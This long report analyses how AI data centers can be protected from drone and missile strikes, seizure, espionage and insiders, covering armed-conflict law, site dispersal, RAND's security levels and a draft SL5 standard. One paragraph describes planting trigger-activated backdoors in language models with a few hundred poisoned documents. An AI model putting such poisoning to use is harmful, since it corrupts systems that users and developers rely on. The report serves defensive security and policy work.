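| Underground halls | Drones and many missiles | Hits on surface equipment | The most per square meter |

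Developers should keep backups of their training runs in another region so that a drone strike doesn't destroy months of training. These backups are called checkpoints, and they contain the model's weights and the other numbers the training software needs to resume. At about 14 bytes per weight, a checkpoint for a trillion-weight model takes up 14 terabytes. A 100-gigabit connection could copy it to another region in about 20 minutes, and commercial storage would cost roughly $300 a month.

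The backup must also be stored where the same attack cannot reach it. A Russian dating-app start-up kept its backup database in Yandex's cloud and lost access to it when the cloud failed. Days before Russia's 2022 invasion, Ukraine's parliament allowed government data to be moved abroad, so an early Russian missile attack on a government data center did much less harm.

Failover, or switching work to another site, requires spare computing power. Only about 1 percent of American data center space is available, according to the American Security Project, which recommends duplicate systems for essential services, including the AI hardware. For a frontier training cluster, that would mean buying a second one and leaving it idle, which no company will do. A more realistic plan is to agree in advance which less important jobs will stop so that essential ones can use their chips. Operators rarely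 rehearse such a switch, Bloomberg Government reports, so even a good plan may fail the first time it is needed.

**Spare transformers.** At the price in the table, a spare transformer pays for itself if it saves the owner of a site like New Carlisle about half a day of downtime. Operators should store it well away from the transformers it would replace. A transformer can weigh hundreds of tons and takes weeks to move and install, so a spare shortens an outage but doesn't prevent it.

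**Separate power and cooling.** A site with two substations on opposite sides and several independent cooling plants can lose one and keep much of its capacity. Distance helps more than it might seem, because the distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows only with the cube root of the explosive:

damage distance ∝ (mass of explosive)^(1/3)

A missile carrying 500 kilograms of explosive causes damage only about 2.2 times as far away as a drone carrying 50 kilograms. Cooling systems that keep outside air away from the servers would prevent the kind of soot damage T-invariant described. Builders can include these measures cheaply in a new design, but adding them to a finished site is much harder.

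**Walls and shelters.** Ukraine surrounds transformers with stone-filled wire cages, called gabions, to catch fragments, and builds concrete shelters that Ukrainian officials say can withstand a direct drone hit. These defenses work well for compact equipment. A typical data center covers about 100,000 square feet (9,300 square meters), and AI sites can be far larger, so a roof strong enough to stop a drone would cost much more. Heavy missiles and bombs would still get through. Brian Levine, a former federal prosecutor, told Bloomberg Government that a data center can do very little against a bomb from an F-16.

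Radar, cameras and microphones can detect approaching drones. Ukraine has placed thousands of acoustic sensors, reportedly at about $400 to $500 each, to track drones by their engine noise. A drone detected 10 kilometers away and flying at 180 kilometers an hour arrives in 200 seconds. That is enough time for staff to take shelter and close air intakes, or for a crew already on duty to fire at it.

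**Jamming and interception.** Jamming drowns out the radio link to a drone's pilot or the satellite signals it navigates by. It fails against drones that follow a stored map with a camera or trail a fiber-optic cable, and it can disrupt aircraft and phones nearby. Interception works on any drone that the defender can hit. Ukraine's interceptor drones cost a few thousand dollars each, while a Patriot missile costs about $4 million and an Iranian Shahed drone perhaps $20,000 to $50,000. Cheap interceptors are therefore the only ones a defender can afford to use against large numbers of drones. If each interception succeeds with probability p, and n drones attack, then:

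chance that at least one gets through = 1 − pⁿ

A defense that stops 90 percent of drones has a 65 percent chance of letting at least one through when ten attack, and an 88 percent chance when twenty do. Interception is still worth having, because on average only two of those twenty would get through, but it works best at a site that can survive two hits.

**Underground halls.** Ukraine is moving some of its digital infrastructure underground, and the UAE is considering the same for part of its planned AI campus. Rock or deep soil protects the servers from nearly all drones. But the substation that supplies a gigawatt of electricity and the cooling towers that release it as heat stay on the surface. An attacker who hit these could still stop the cluster for months, though the owner would keep the chips, which are the most expensive part and the hardest to replace in a shortage.

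The American Security Project estimates that the United States needs to spend an extra $2 billion on cyber and physical defenses by 2030, which is about 6 percent of the estimated cost of New Carlisle alone. That might pay for backups, spare parts and better fences across the industry, but not for much air defense or underground construction.

### Who may shoot down a drone in the United States

A data center's owner may not shoot down a drone. Federal law treats drones as aircraft, and anyone who destroys one without authority risks up to 20 years in prison. Federal communications law also prohibits private jamming. Some sensors are legally risky too, because intercepting the signals between a drone and its pilot may break wiretapping law. Owners can use cameras, microphones and properly licensed radar without that legal risk.

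Congress has authorized the Departments of Defense, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security to disable drones, mainly to protect certain sites and events. In December 2025 it extended this authority to state and local police through the SAFER SKIES Act, part of the annual defense bill. Officers must first complete federal training and may use only approved equipment.

These laws are suited to stopping a hobbyist or a saboteur with one small drone, but not an attack by long-range drones, because trained officers would already have to be at the site. In a war, the armed forces could shoot down enemy drones under their ordinary powers of national defense, but they have few short-range air defenses at home and many other places to protect. Letting private guards shoot at or jam drones would protect data centers sooner, but mistakes could endanger airliners, and falling drones and stray shots could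 hurt people nearby. Stationing trained police at the largest sites, at the owners' expense, looks like a better compromise.

### When a data center becomes a lawful target

The main legal test for what an attacker may target comes from Article 52 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. An attacker may target an object only if the object makes an "effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers a "definite military advantage" at the time. The United States and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but lawyers widely regard this test as binding on every country.

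A data center that runs an army's targeting software during a war clearly meets the first condition. It probably meets the second too, unless the software would switch to another site within seconds, in which case the attacker gains little. Even then, the attacker may not strike if the harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. It must also do everything feasible to check that the target is a military one, and may not attack on suspicion alone. According to the American Security Project, Iranian state media said that Iran hit the AWS sites to find out whether they hosted American military and intelligence work. If that was the reason, Iran attacked before making the required check.

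Retaliation is not a legal justification either, because the protocol, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Ukraine therefore cannot justify hitting Yandex by citing Russian strikes on its own data centers, but it could point to any use of Yandex's computing by Russian forces. Russia's defense ministry made a similar argument when it claimed that Ukrainian data centers process intelligence for the Ukrainian army. If true, the claim could make those data centers lawful targets, but it would not justify attacks on the rest of the industry.

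Lawyers disagree about several points that matter for AI:

- **Shared buildings.** Many lawyers hold that military use of one part makes the whole building a target, subject to the limit on civilian harm. Others would protect any part that the attacker could realistically spare. The dispute matters less for a cloud data center, where military and civilian jobs may run on neighboring servers and move between them.
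- **Data.** Most of the experts who wrote the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential 2017 study of the law on cyber operations, concluded that data is not an "object". The International Committee of the Red Cross worries that this view would leave essential civilian records with too little protection. On the narrow view, an attacker might not have to count the permanent loss of customers' files in Bahrain as civilian damage at all, though it would have to count injuries and physical damage that resulted.
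- **Economic value.** The United States considers some industries that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil exports, to be lawful targets. Most other countries that have taken a position reject this. On the American view, a large AI company whose revenue pays for a war might qualify even if no soldier used its services.
- **Training.** An object's purpose includes its intended future use. A cluster that is training a model for the armed forces might therefore qualify before the model is finished. The case is weak if the model is a general one that the army may buy someday, because the advantage of destroying the cluster is then speculative.

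Governments can reduce the risk to civilians by keeping military work out of shared buildings. The protocol requires its members to separate military and civilian uses as far as feasible, and Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*, argues that mixing them has become a liability. The Pentagon has instead come to rely on commercial AI and cloud companies. It could require them to run its classified work in separate buildings, though this would be less efficient. Those buildings would become clearer targets, but an enemy would lose its best legal argument for attacking the others.

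## Choosing where to build training clusters

Much of a data center's safety depends on where operators build it, because there are limits to how much they can harden it afterward. Companies must decide whether to build at home or abroad, and whether to use one large site or several smaller ones. A site in the Gulf may come with eager investors and government-built power stations, but it is within range of Iranian drones. Splitting a cluster makes it harder to destroy, but it also adds sites to guard and can slow training.

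### Where the computing is now

The five largest AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks are all in the United States. The table gives its estimates from late November 2026 and adds a large Chinese site from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). The power figures leave out cooling.

| Site | Chip owner | Power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
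| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 |

About 80 percent of the power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Sites next to each other in the table could therefore be in the wrong order, but Horinger is far behind even allowing for this error. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

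Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips China made itself. The American share seems to be rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter's summary of Epoch AI's data, puts it at 78 percent for the first half of 2026.

The Gulf's share is probably no more than a few percent. All the data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), including those that do no AI work, used about 3 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). That is an average of about 340 megawatts, roughly a quarter of the capacity of Colossus 2. The announced targets of Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE are much larger, totaling between 8 and 10 gigawatts according to CSIS's *What the Iran War Is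 Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a cluster's location does not determine who uses it. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that in November 2026 about a fifth of China's AI compute was rented in other countries. The new remote-access rule targets this supply.

### Why companies build abroad

American developers complain most about power. Projects totaling about 2,300 gigawatts are waiting to connect to the American grid, and a new AI campus can wait for years. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that some counties have also stopped approving data centers and that several states are considering doing the same. But it says the United States still gets power to new sites faster than almost any other country, partly because developers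 build their own power plants beside their data centers.

Getting power quickly matters more to these companies than getting it cheaply. An H100 uses about $1,000 of electricity a year at American prices and rents for about $2 an hour, according to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026). A chip left idle for a month by a lack of power therefore loses about $1,460 in rent, more than its electricity costs for a year. The disagreement among sources about Gulf energy prices therefore matters less. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* describes the region's energy as low-cost, while Epoch AI cites a researcher at the think tank GovAI who finds that energy costs more in the UAE than in the United States. The National argues that the UAE's real advantage is coordination, since state-backed companies plan power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together.

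Money is another attraction. The sovereign wealth funds of the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar hold more than $5 trillion, and Epoch AI suggests that AI companies plan data centers in the Gulf partly to win over these investors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a leaked memo that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, later co-led a $30 billion investment in Anthropic in February 2026, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). Gulf investors put tens of billions of dollars a year into AI, which matters much more to a company like Anthropic than to Microsoft or Amazon, which can pay for data centers from their own profits. The pursuit of Gulf money explains some foreign sites, but it doesn't show that they are good places for a cluster, because the same money can pay for data centers in Texas.

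Local demand is a better reason to build abroad, but only for inference, because training doesn't benefit from being near users. Users get answers sooner from a nearby data center, and some governments and banks must keep their data inside the country.

### Seizure, pressure and diversion

A host government can take a data center without attacking it. In 2022, after Western sanctions, Russia let its airlines keep more than 400 leased foreign aircraft, worth about $10 billion. A friendly democracy may also intervene, as the Dutch government did when it took control of Nexperia's main decisions. Seized chips would probably work for years, because the off-switches that could stop them have been proposed but not built. The owner could try to delete its model weights remotely if it still had a connection.

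A host country is unlikely to seize a cluster outright while it wants more American chips. Brookings is more concerned that local law may let officials demand a company's data or change how it operates, and that a country hosting a large part of America's computing could use it as leverage in a dispute. Washington also has leverage over hosts. For example, two of the UAE's main AI companies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, can buy advanced American chips without a license only until April 6, 2027. After that, they must have become American companies or ask BIS for an opinion, and EnterpriseAM notes that the rule does not define what becoming American involves. Washington's leverage should last as long as each new generation of chips makes the old one much less valuable.

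Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had already brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI compute and is much higher than the estimates given earlier. Smuggled chips are more likely to come from shell companies that resell crates of servers than from a guarded campus with a well-known American tenant, who would notice missing cabinets. At such a campus, the greater risk is that a prohibited customer rents the chips.

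Brookings concludes that the useful question is which work can safely be done at which sites. The easiest work to place abroad is running a model that the public can already use. If the site is lost, customers lose service, but the developer still has the model at home. The developer's best unreleased models are the hardest to place abroad, since a theft could give a rival months of progress and there is little benefit to keeping them there.

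### American and Chinese tenants in one building

Many companies rent server space in buildings they share with other companies, an arrangement called colocation. Colocation accounts for about a fifth of the world's computing capacity, according to *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026). American and Chinese companies are looking for space in the same crowded Southeast Asian markets, and landlords rarely reveal who their other tenants are. An American company's servers may therefore be a few inches from those of a Chinese company that must obey Beijing's intelligence laws.

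Tenants in the same data center share power, cooling and network connections, and short-term contractors often replace servers. A contractor or another tenant with regular access could plant a listening device nearby or swap a part for one altered to send data out. Flaws in the software that separates tenants, or in the building's management system, might also let one tenant see or disrupt another's work.

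Neighboring buildings can pose a weaker version of the problem. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the technology analyst Jimmy Goodrich describes a large Nvidia cluster near Singapore across the street from a data center run by the Chinese company GDS. Both were on land developed by the Malaysian company YTL. Being in separate buildings keeps GDS's staff away from the cluster's cabinets, but the two sites may still share contractors, cables or a substation.

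Shah and Feldman cite no case in which one tenant stole a model from another. The largest training clusters fill whole buildings, so the risk of such theft is greater for smaller jobs and for inference. This is still a serious security gap, because inference servers also hold the model's weights.

American rules do little about shared buildings. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have required companies to keep the most sensitive weights on servers separate from other companies' data. The Commerce Department also drafted limits on Chinese equipment in American data centers but shelved them in early 2026. The November remote-access rule covers the use of American chips, so it would not apply to a Chinese tenant that brought its own servers. A developer can protect itself by renting a whole building, or at least a separate hall with its own entrance and staff, and by requiring the landlord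 to name the other tenants. Because space is scarce, landlords can easily refuse smaller customers.

### The UAE-US AI campus

The United States and the UAE announced the largest overseas project in May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 5-gigawatt campus that would start with a 1-gigawatt data center. G42, which the UAE's national security adviser controls, leads the project. In return for Nvidia's chips and other American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

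The first gigawatt of the campus, called Stargate UAE, will cost about $30 billion. G42 is building it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. At full load it would use almost three times as much electricity as all the UAE's data centers did in 2025, and the whole campus would use about a quarter as much as the country does now.

In April 2026, a month after the strikes on Amazon's data centers, Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE. It included a map of the site captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Reuters' sources confirmed the location. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had already attacked. In October, a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guard warned that AI facilities across the region could be targets if the war resumed.

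Reuters reported on September 11 that the UAE was revising its plans, citing six unnamed people, including an American official and a Western diplomat. Four of them said the single 26-square-kilometer campus would probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials were considering underground halls, and two of the sources said the most sensitive data, such as the military's, might go inside mountains. The UAE's mountains are in the north and northeast, closer to the Iranian mainland than Abu Dhabi is, so sites there would get less warning of an attack, and the protection from the rock would have to compensate. The redesign also includes interceptors and jamming equipment.

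G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned, and that it continuously reviewed the details for security and resilience. This is consistent with the report, because the sources expected the first phase to go ahead where it is, with some added protection, and the dispersal would affect the four gigawatts that nobody has started to build. In August the chief commercial officer of Khazna, G42's data center company, said the war had not delayed delivery, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). By October the first 200 megawatts were almost finished, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?*. But Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, notes that Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the redesign or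 how it would affect the cost and schedule.

The Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* argues that Iran failed to frighten investors away from the region. Construction in Abu Dhabi supports this, but companies had committed to the phase being built, and bought much of its equipment, before the war. Their decisions about the remaining four gigawatts will be better evidence.

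### One large site or five small ones

Suppose an attack or accident destroys any given site with probability p. A company that puts all its chips in one place loses p of them on average. If it spreads them evenly over five sites, the average loss is the same:

5 × p × 1/5 = p

Spreading training clusters across five sites that fail independently lowers the chance of losing everything from p, the chance that any one site fails, to p⁵. If p is 10 percent, the chance of losing everything falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000.

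The Gulf strikes were not independent, though, so suppose instead that there is a 20 percent chance of war, and that in a war each site has a 50 percent chance of being destroyed. Each site's overall risk is still 10 percent, but the chance of losing all five is now:

0.2 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.6 percent

This is about 600 times the figure for independent sites, though it is still far better than the 10 percent for a single site.

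Dispersing a cluster increases the risk of theft. An attacker would have to bomb all five sites to destroy the cluster, but a spy could steal the whole model by copying the weights at any one of them. The table assumes that each site holds a full copy of the weights and has a 2 percent chance of a theft, independent of the others.

| | One site | Five sites |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss of chips | 10% | 10% |
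| Chance of losing all the chips in the war example | 10% | 0.6% |
| Chance that someone steals the weights | 2% | 9.6% |
| Length of fence for 26 square kilometers | 20 km | 46 km |

The fence figures assume square sites. Each site also needs its own guards, air defenses, grid connection, backup power and cooling. For a company in Ohio, where theft is much more likely than a missile strike, one well-guarded site is better. In Abu Dhabi, the threat of attack is serious enough to justify several sites, especially if the most valuable weights are kept at only one or two of them.

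### Training across several sites

How far apart chips can be depends on how often they need to exchange data. Chips in the same server exchange data many times while they process a single batch of text, so they have to be close together. Separate sites can each hold a full copy of the model, train it on different text and combine their changes only at the end of each step.

For a model with a trillion weights, stored at 2 bytes each, the changes come to 2 terabytes. Over a link that carries 10 terabits a second, sending them takes:

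2 terabytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10 terabits per second = 1.6 seconds

If each step otherwise takes 10 seconds and the chips wait for the transfer, splitting a 90-day run between two sites adds about two weeks. Each site sends more data as the number of sites grows. With the usual method of combining changes among n sites, each site sends 2 × (n − 1)/n times the size of the changes. With five sites, each sends 3.2 terabytes per step, which takes about 2.6 seconds.

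Engineers can hide much of this delay by sending the first changes while the chips are still computing the rest. They can also combine the changes less often. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which eight groups of chips communicated 500 times less than usual with no loss of quality. But their models had at most 400 million weights, and differences between the copies may do more harm in a model thousands of times larger. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a related method to train a 10-billion-weight model with chips on three continents.

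The largest developers already train models across a few big data centers joined by very fast links. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model in several data centers, and OpenAI said the same of GPT-4.5 in 2025. Microsoft has connected its Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin so they can work on one job. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by a company that installs AI hardware, relays the claim that a Chinese network linking 40 cities reaches 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data center. That figure is weak evidence without independent tests on a large model.

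Distance between sites would be a minor problem for the UAE. A signal takes only about 3 milliseconds to travel 300 kilometers through fiber and back, so the capacity of the links would matter much more. Much of the planned work is serving users, which each site can do without links to the others. The UAE's ambassador in Washington has promoted the campus as a way to serve roughly half the world's population, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). Even if G42 split the 5 gigawatts among ten sites, each would have enough power to train a large model by itself, and more than Epoch AI expects Horinger to have in 2028.

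## Protecting training clusters from spies and insiders

Dividing a training cluster among several sites makes it harder to bomb but gives spies more places to break in. RAND, an American research organization, has defined five levels of security to help AI developers keep intruders out. In March 2026 a group of security specialists published the first draft of a standard for the highest level, SL5. No leading developer appears to have claimed that level yet.

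### What an intruder wants

The most obvious target is the model weights. To run a stolen model, a thief needs only the weights, chips and the design of the model's network, which the weights themselves may reveal (RAND, 2024, *Securing AI Model Weights*). RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. Neither seems to have required sophisticated hacking. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral said that an employee of one of its customers had leaked one of its models.

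An intruder may instead want the methods behind a model, such as a better training recipe or a new way to clean data. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimates that better methods increase efficiency about threefold each year. A rival that stole a year's worth of them would therefore gain about as much as it would from tripling its chips, as long as it had engineers who could use them. Unlike stolen weights, which give the thief one model, a good method improves every model the thief trains afterward.

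Methods are also easier to steal, because some are short enough to explain in a phone call. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read employees' discussions of its technology, but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. OpenAI did not notify the authorities because it judged that the hacker was acting alone, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer with ties to Chinese companies, of stealing thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the software that links them into clusters. He had pasted the text into a note-taking app on his work laptop and saved the notes as PDF files.

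Third, the intruder may want to change the model. Poisoned text in the training data can give the model a backdoor, so that it behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion weights. Their backdoor only made the models produce gibberish. A hostile state would probably prefer a model that writes code with hidden flaws, which may be harder to achieve.

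### Why AI clusters are harder to protect than ordinary data centers

Ordinary data centers rely heavily on firewalls at the boundary to inspect what goes in and out. In a training cluster, most of the traffic stays inside because the chips constantly exchange results. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) concludes that this makes the usual inspection points much less useful. The internal networks are also so fast that security software would slow the training if it checked every message. A typical AI server has eight network cards, and a single 400-gigabit-per-second card can move the 2 terabytes of a trillion-weight model in 40 seconds.

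A cluster that also serves customers has an unusually large number of users. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, compares AI data centers with the scientific supercomputers they grew out of. An AI service accepts long, free-form requests from strangers and may fetch outside documents to answer them. Tenants sometimes share chips, and if the software does not clear a chip's memory between jobs, the next tenant may be able to read what is left there. Inside the company, researchers, engineers and contractors need access to do their work. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, also need access, and Guo and Tomlinson count them as insiders too.

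The hardware is new, and outsiders have had little time to study it. Every AI chip, network card and storage controller runs its own firmware below the operating system, where ordinary security software can't inspect it. The management controllers described earlier are especially dangerous because an intruder who takes over the network that connects them may be able to reach every server in the cluster.

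Finally, some hardware in the largest clusters fails every day, and sometimes every hour, so technicians are always opening cabinets and swapping parts. AI chips also occasionally produce wrong results without any error message, so the owner could mistake sabotage for a faulty chip. Checkpoints are another weakness, because a backup kept far from the cluster for safety gives thieves another copy of the model to target.

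### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines each level by the attacker it should stop. The table gives the limits of each attacker's resources and some typical defenses. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the definitions from the 2024 report, and the defenses come mainly from their own extension of the scale to methods.

| Level | Attacker | Attacker's resources | Examples of defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
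| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Two-step logins, encrypted disks |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, access by job role |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million | Monitoring for insider threats, no personal devices or removable drives |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading states | 100 experts, a year, $10 million | Networks with no outside connection, shielded rooms, two-person access |
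| SL5 | The same states' top priorities | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion | Full isolation, government-style vetting, no remote work |

The defenses are cumulative, so a developer at SL4 also needs everything from SL1 to SL3. RAND says defenses at each of the first four levels can "likely" stop most attacks by the attackers that level is designed for, but for SL5 it says only that someone could plausibly claim this.

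Whether a developer needs SL4 or SL5 security depends on how much a government wants its model. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, so a frontier developer should expect to be the target of one. Those powers reserve SL5-type operations for a handful of priorities. A billion dollars is more than many models cost to train, so a government would spend that much on an SL5-type operation only to get a model it could not build itself.

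A developer can choose different levels of protection for its weights and its methods. If it shields its servers but lets researchers discuss their work in a bar, it has strong protection for its weights but very little for its methods. The 2024 report lists 38 ways to steal weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a page by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal methods. The six additions mostly involve watching or talking to people, for example by reading a screen over someone's shoulder or questioning a former employee. Their experts thought that even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, including exposed passwords and careless former staff.

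### Shielded buildings and isolated enclaves

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out what the highest level would require. They lead the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 whose contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. Their goal is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft covers only the measures that take years to prepare. They have in mind a company whose AI does most of its research, because such a company would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, and so could better afford to isolate it.

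The outer layer is the building, for which the draft borrows from the US government's rules for rooms where officials handle its most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, normally without windows, and people enter through a small chamber whose two doors cannot open at the same time. Wireless devices are forbidden, so all equipment must use cables.

Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals and draws slightly different amounts of power depending on what it is calculating. A spy with a sensitive receiver can sometimes work out an encryption key from these signals, and IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against this. The draft requires filtered power supplies and metal shielding around the rooms. Cabinets that hold the most sensitive models need 100 decibels of shielding, enough to weaken the power of an escaping signal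 by a factor of 10 billion, though Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether cabinets need that much.

The SL5 network has no connection to the outside world. Inside it, the weights sit in smaller isolated areas called weight enclaves. Only programs that the company has tested and cryptographically signed may run in these enclaves, so a researcher can't just try a few lines of new code on the model. AI agents can run experiments that nobody has fully reviewed, but only on confined machines elsewhere on the network.

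The draft standard is weakest on incoming data. It requires developers to hold outside data in a separate area, screen it for poisoning and have people review at least a sample of what the screening software flags. But Thiergart and colleagues concede that no existing method reliably detects poisoned data from a sophisticated attacker, so a developer could follow the whole standard and still train a backdoor into its model.

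### How a limit on outgoing data slows a thief

The most useful idea in the draft is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. It works because model weights are enormous and most useful outputs are small:

output limit = size of the weights ÷ time the theft should take

For a model of 2 terabytes and a theft that should take a year, the limit is:

2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 31,500,000 seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes a second

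That is 63 kilobytes a second, or half a megabit, about the speed of an early home broadband line. The table compares this rate with faster connections, assuming the thief gets all the capacity and a token of text takes 4 bytes.

| Output limit | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Text it could carry instead |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits a second | Under 3 minutes | 3 billion tokens a second |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 31 million tokens a second |
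| 10 megabits a second | 19 days | 310,000 tokens a second |
| 0.5 megabits a second | A year | 16,000 tokens a second |

The limit holds even if the intruder controls every computer in the enclave, as long as those computers cannot reprogram the device that enforces it. The limit also gives the owner months to notice the theft. If the theft takes a year, the stolen model could be out of date before the thief has all of it, because freely available models follow the best closed ones so closely.

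The thief can speed up the theft by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. This shrinks the model to half a terabyte and cuts the theft to three months, but lowers the model's quality somewhat. If the company keeps the same model in four enclaves, a thief inside all of them could also save time by copying a different quarter from each.

The limit does little to stop other kinds of theft. A one-megabyte training recipe would get out in 16 seconds. An employee could also carry 2 terabytes out on a fingernail-sized memory card, so the draft combines the limit with control over who enters the building. The limit also doesn't stop distillation, in which a rival collects a model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them.

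At half a megabit a second, an enclave could serve about 300 people at once with 50 tokens a second each. That would be enough for a research team that handles mostly text, but far too little for a popular public service. A service that sends a million tokens a second needs 4 megabytes a second, and a thief who took over all of that capacity could copy the model in six days. Output limits therefore suit models that a company keeps for itself, and Thiergart and colleagues say developers need other controls if the outputs are not much smaller than the weights. They have not yet proposed a number for the limit.

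The limit also conflicts with training across several sites. In the method described earlier, each site sends at least 2 terabytes of changes at every step, which would take a year under the limit instead of 1.6 seconds. The draft requires larger transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted drives. It speculates that sites could swap drives once a day, but this would require a training method that works with very infrequent exchanges. For now, a company that wants SL5 protection has to train each model in one place, which makes that place a better target for missiles.

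### Encrypted links and chips that distrust their servers

Offices and data centers on the wider SL5 network can still exchange smaller amounts of data. Each connection must pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. If each device has a 1 percent chance of a flaw known to the attacker, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both have one is 1 in 10,000. Assuming independence is optimistic, since a state that spends years on one target may find a flaw in each. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether any long-distance link can withstand such an attacker.

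The draft treats the server around an AI chip in an enclave as potentially hostile. Data should arrive encrypted, and only the chip should be able to decrypt it. The chip must block the server from reading its memory, encrypt what it sends to other chips and prove through attestation that it is running approved firmware. Nvidia's Blackwell chips do part of this but still rely on the server's main processor for memory isolation, and Nvidia does not promise protection against physical attacks on the chip.

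Developers can't add these features later, so they have to agree on them with the chipmaker before it sends the final design to the foundry. Because a new chip takes years to develop, a developer that wants suitable chips in 2028 needs to be negotiating now. Google can get these features more easily than most developers because it designs its own chips. A company that depends on Nvidia has less influence, especially while Nvidia can sell everything it makes. The draft also calls for buyers to test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery, to check that the promised features work.

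### Vetting and two-person control

The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about people. Spies can bribe, blackmail or seduce an employee, or get one of their own hired. The SL5 draft sorts every job into five sensitivity levels and requires everyone to fill in a long disclosure form modeled on the one for US security clearances. Investigators would also interview candidates for jobs at the top two levels, along with the candidates' references. The company would repeat the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

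A private company can't screen and monitor its staff as well as a government can. The company has no access to intelligence files, so it may never learn that an applicant has met a foreign spy. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also limit how closely it can monitor employees. Thiergart and colleagues call their system the strongest feasible private version and ask whether SL5 is possible without government help.

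Because vetting will miss some people, the draft also requires two people to approve any sensitive operation on the weights. Suppose that n employees can approve such operations and that a foreign service has recruited each with probability p. Then:

chance of at least one recruit = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

chance of at least two recruits = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

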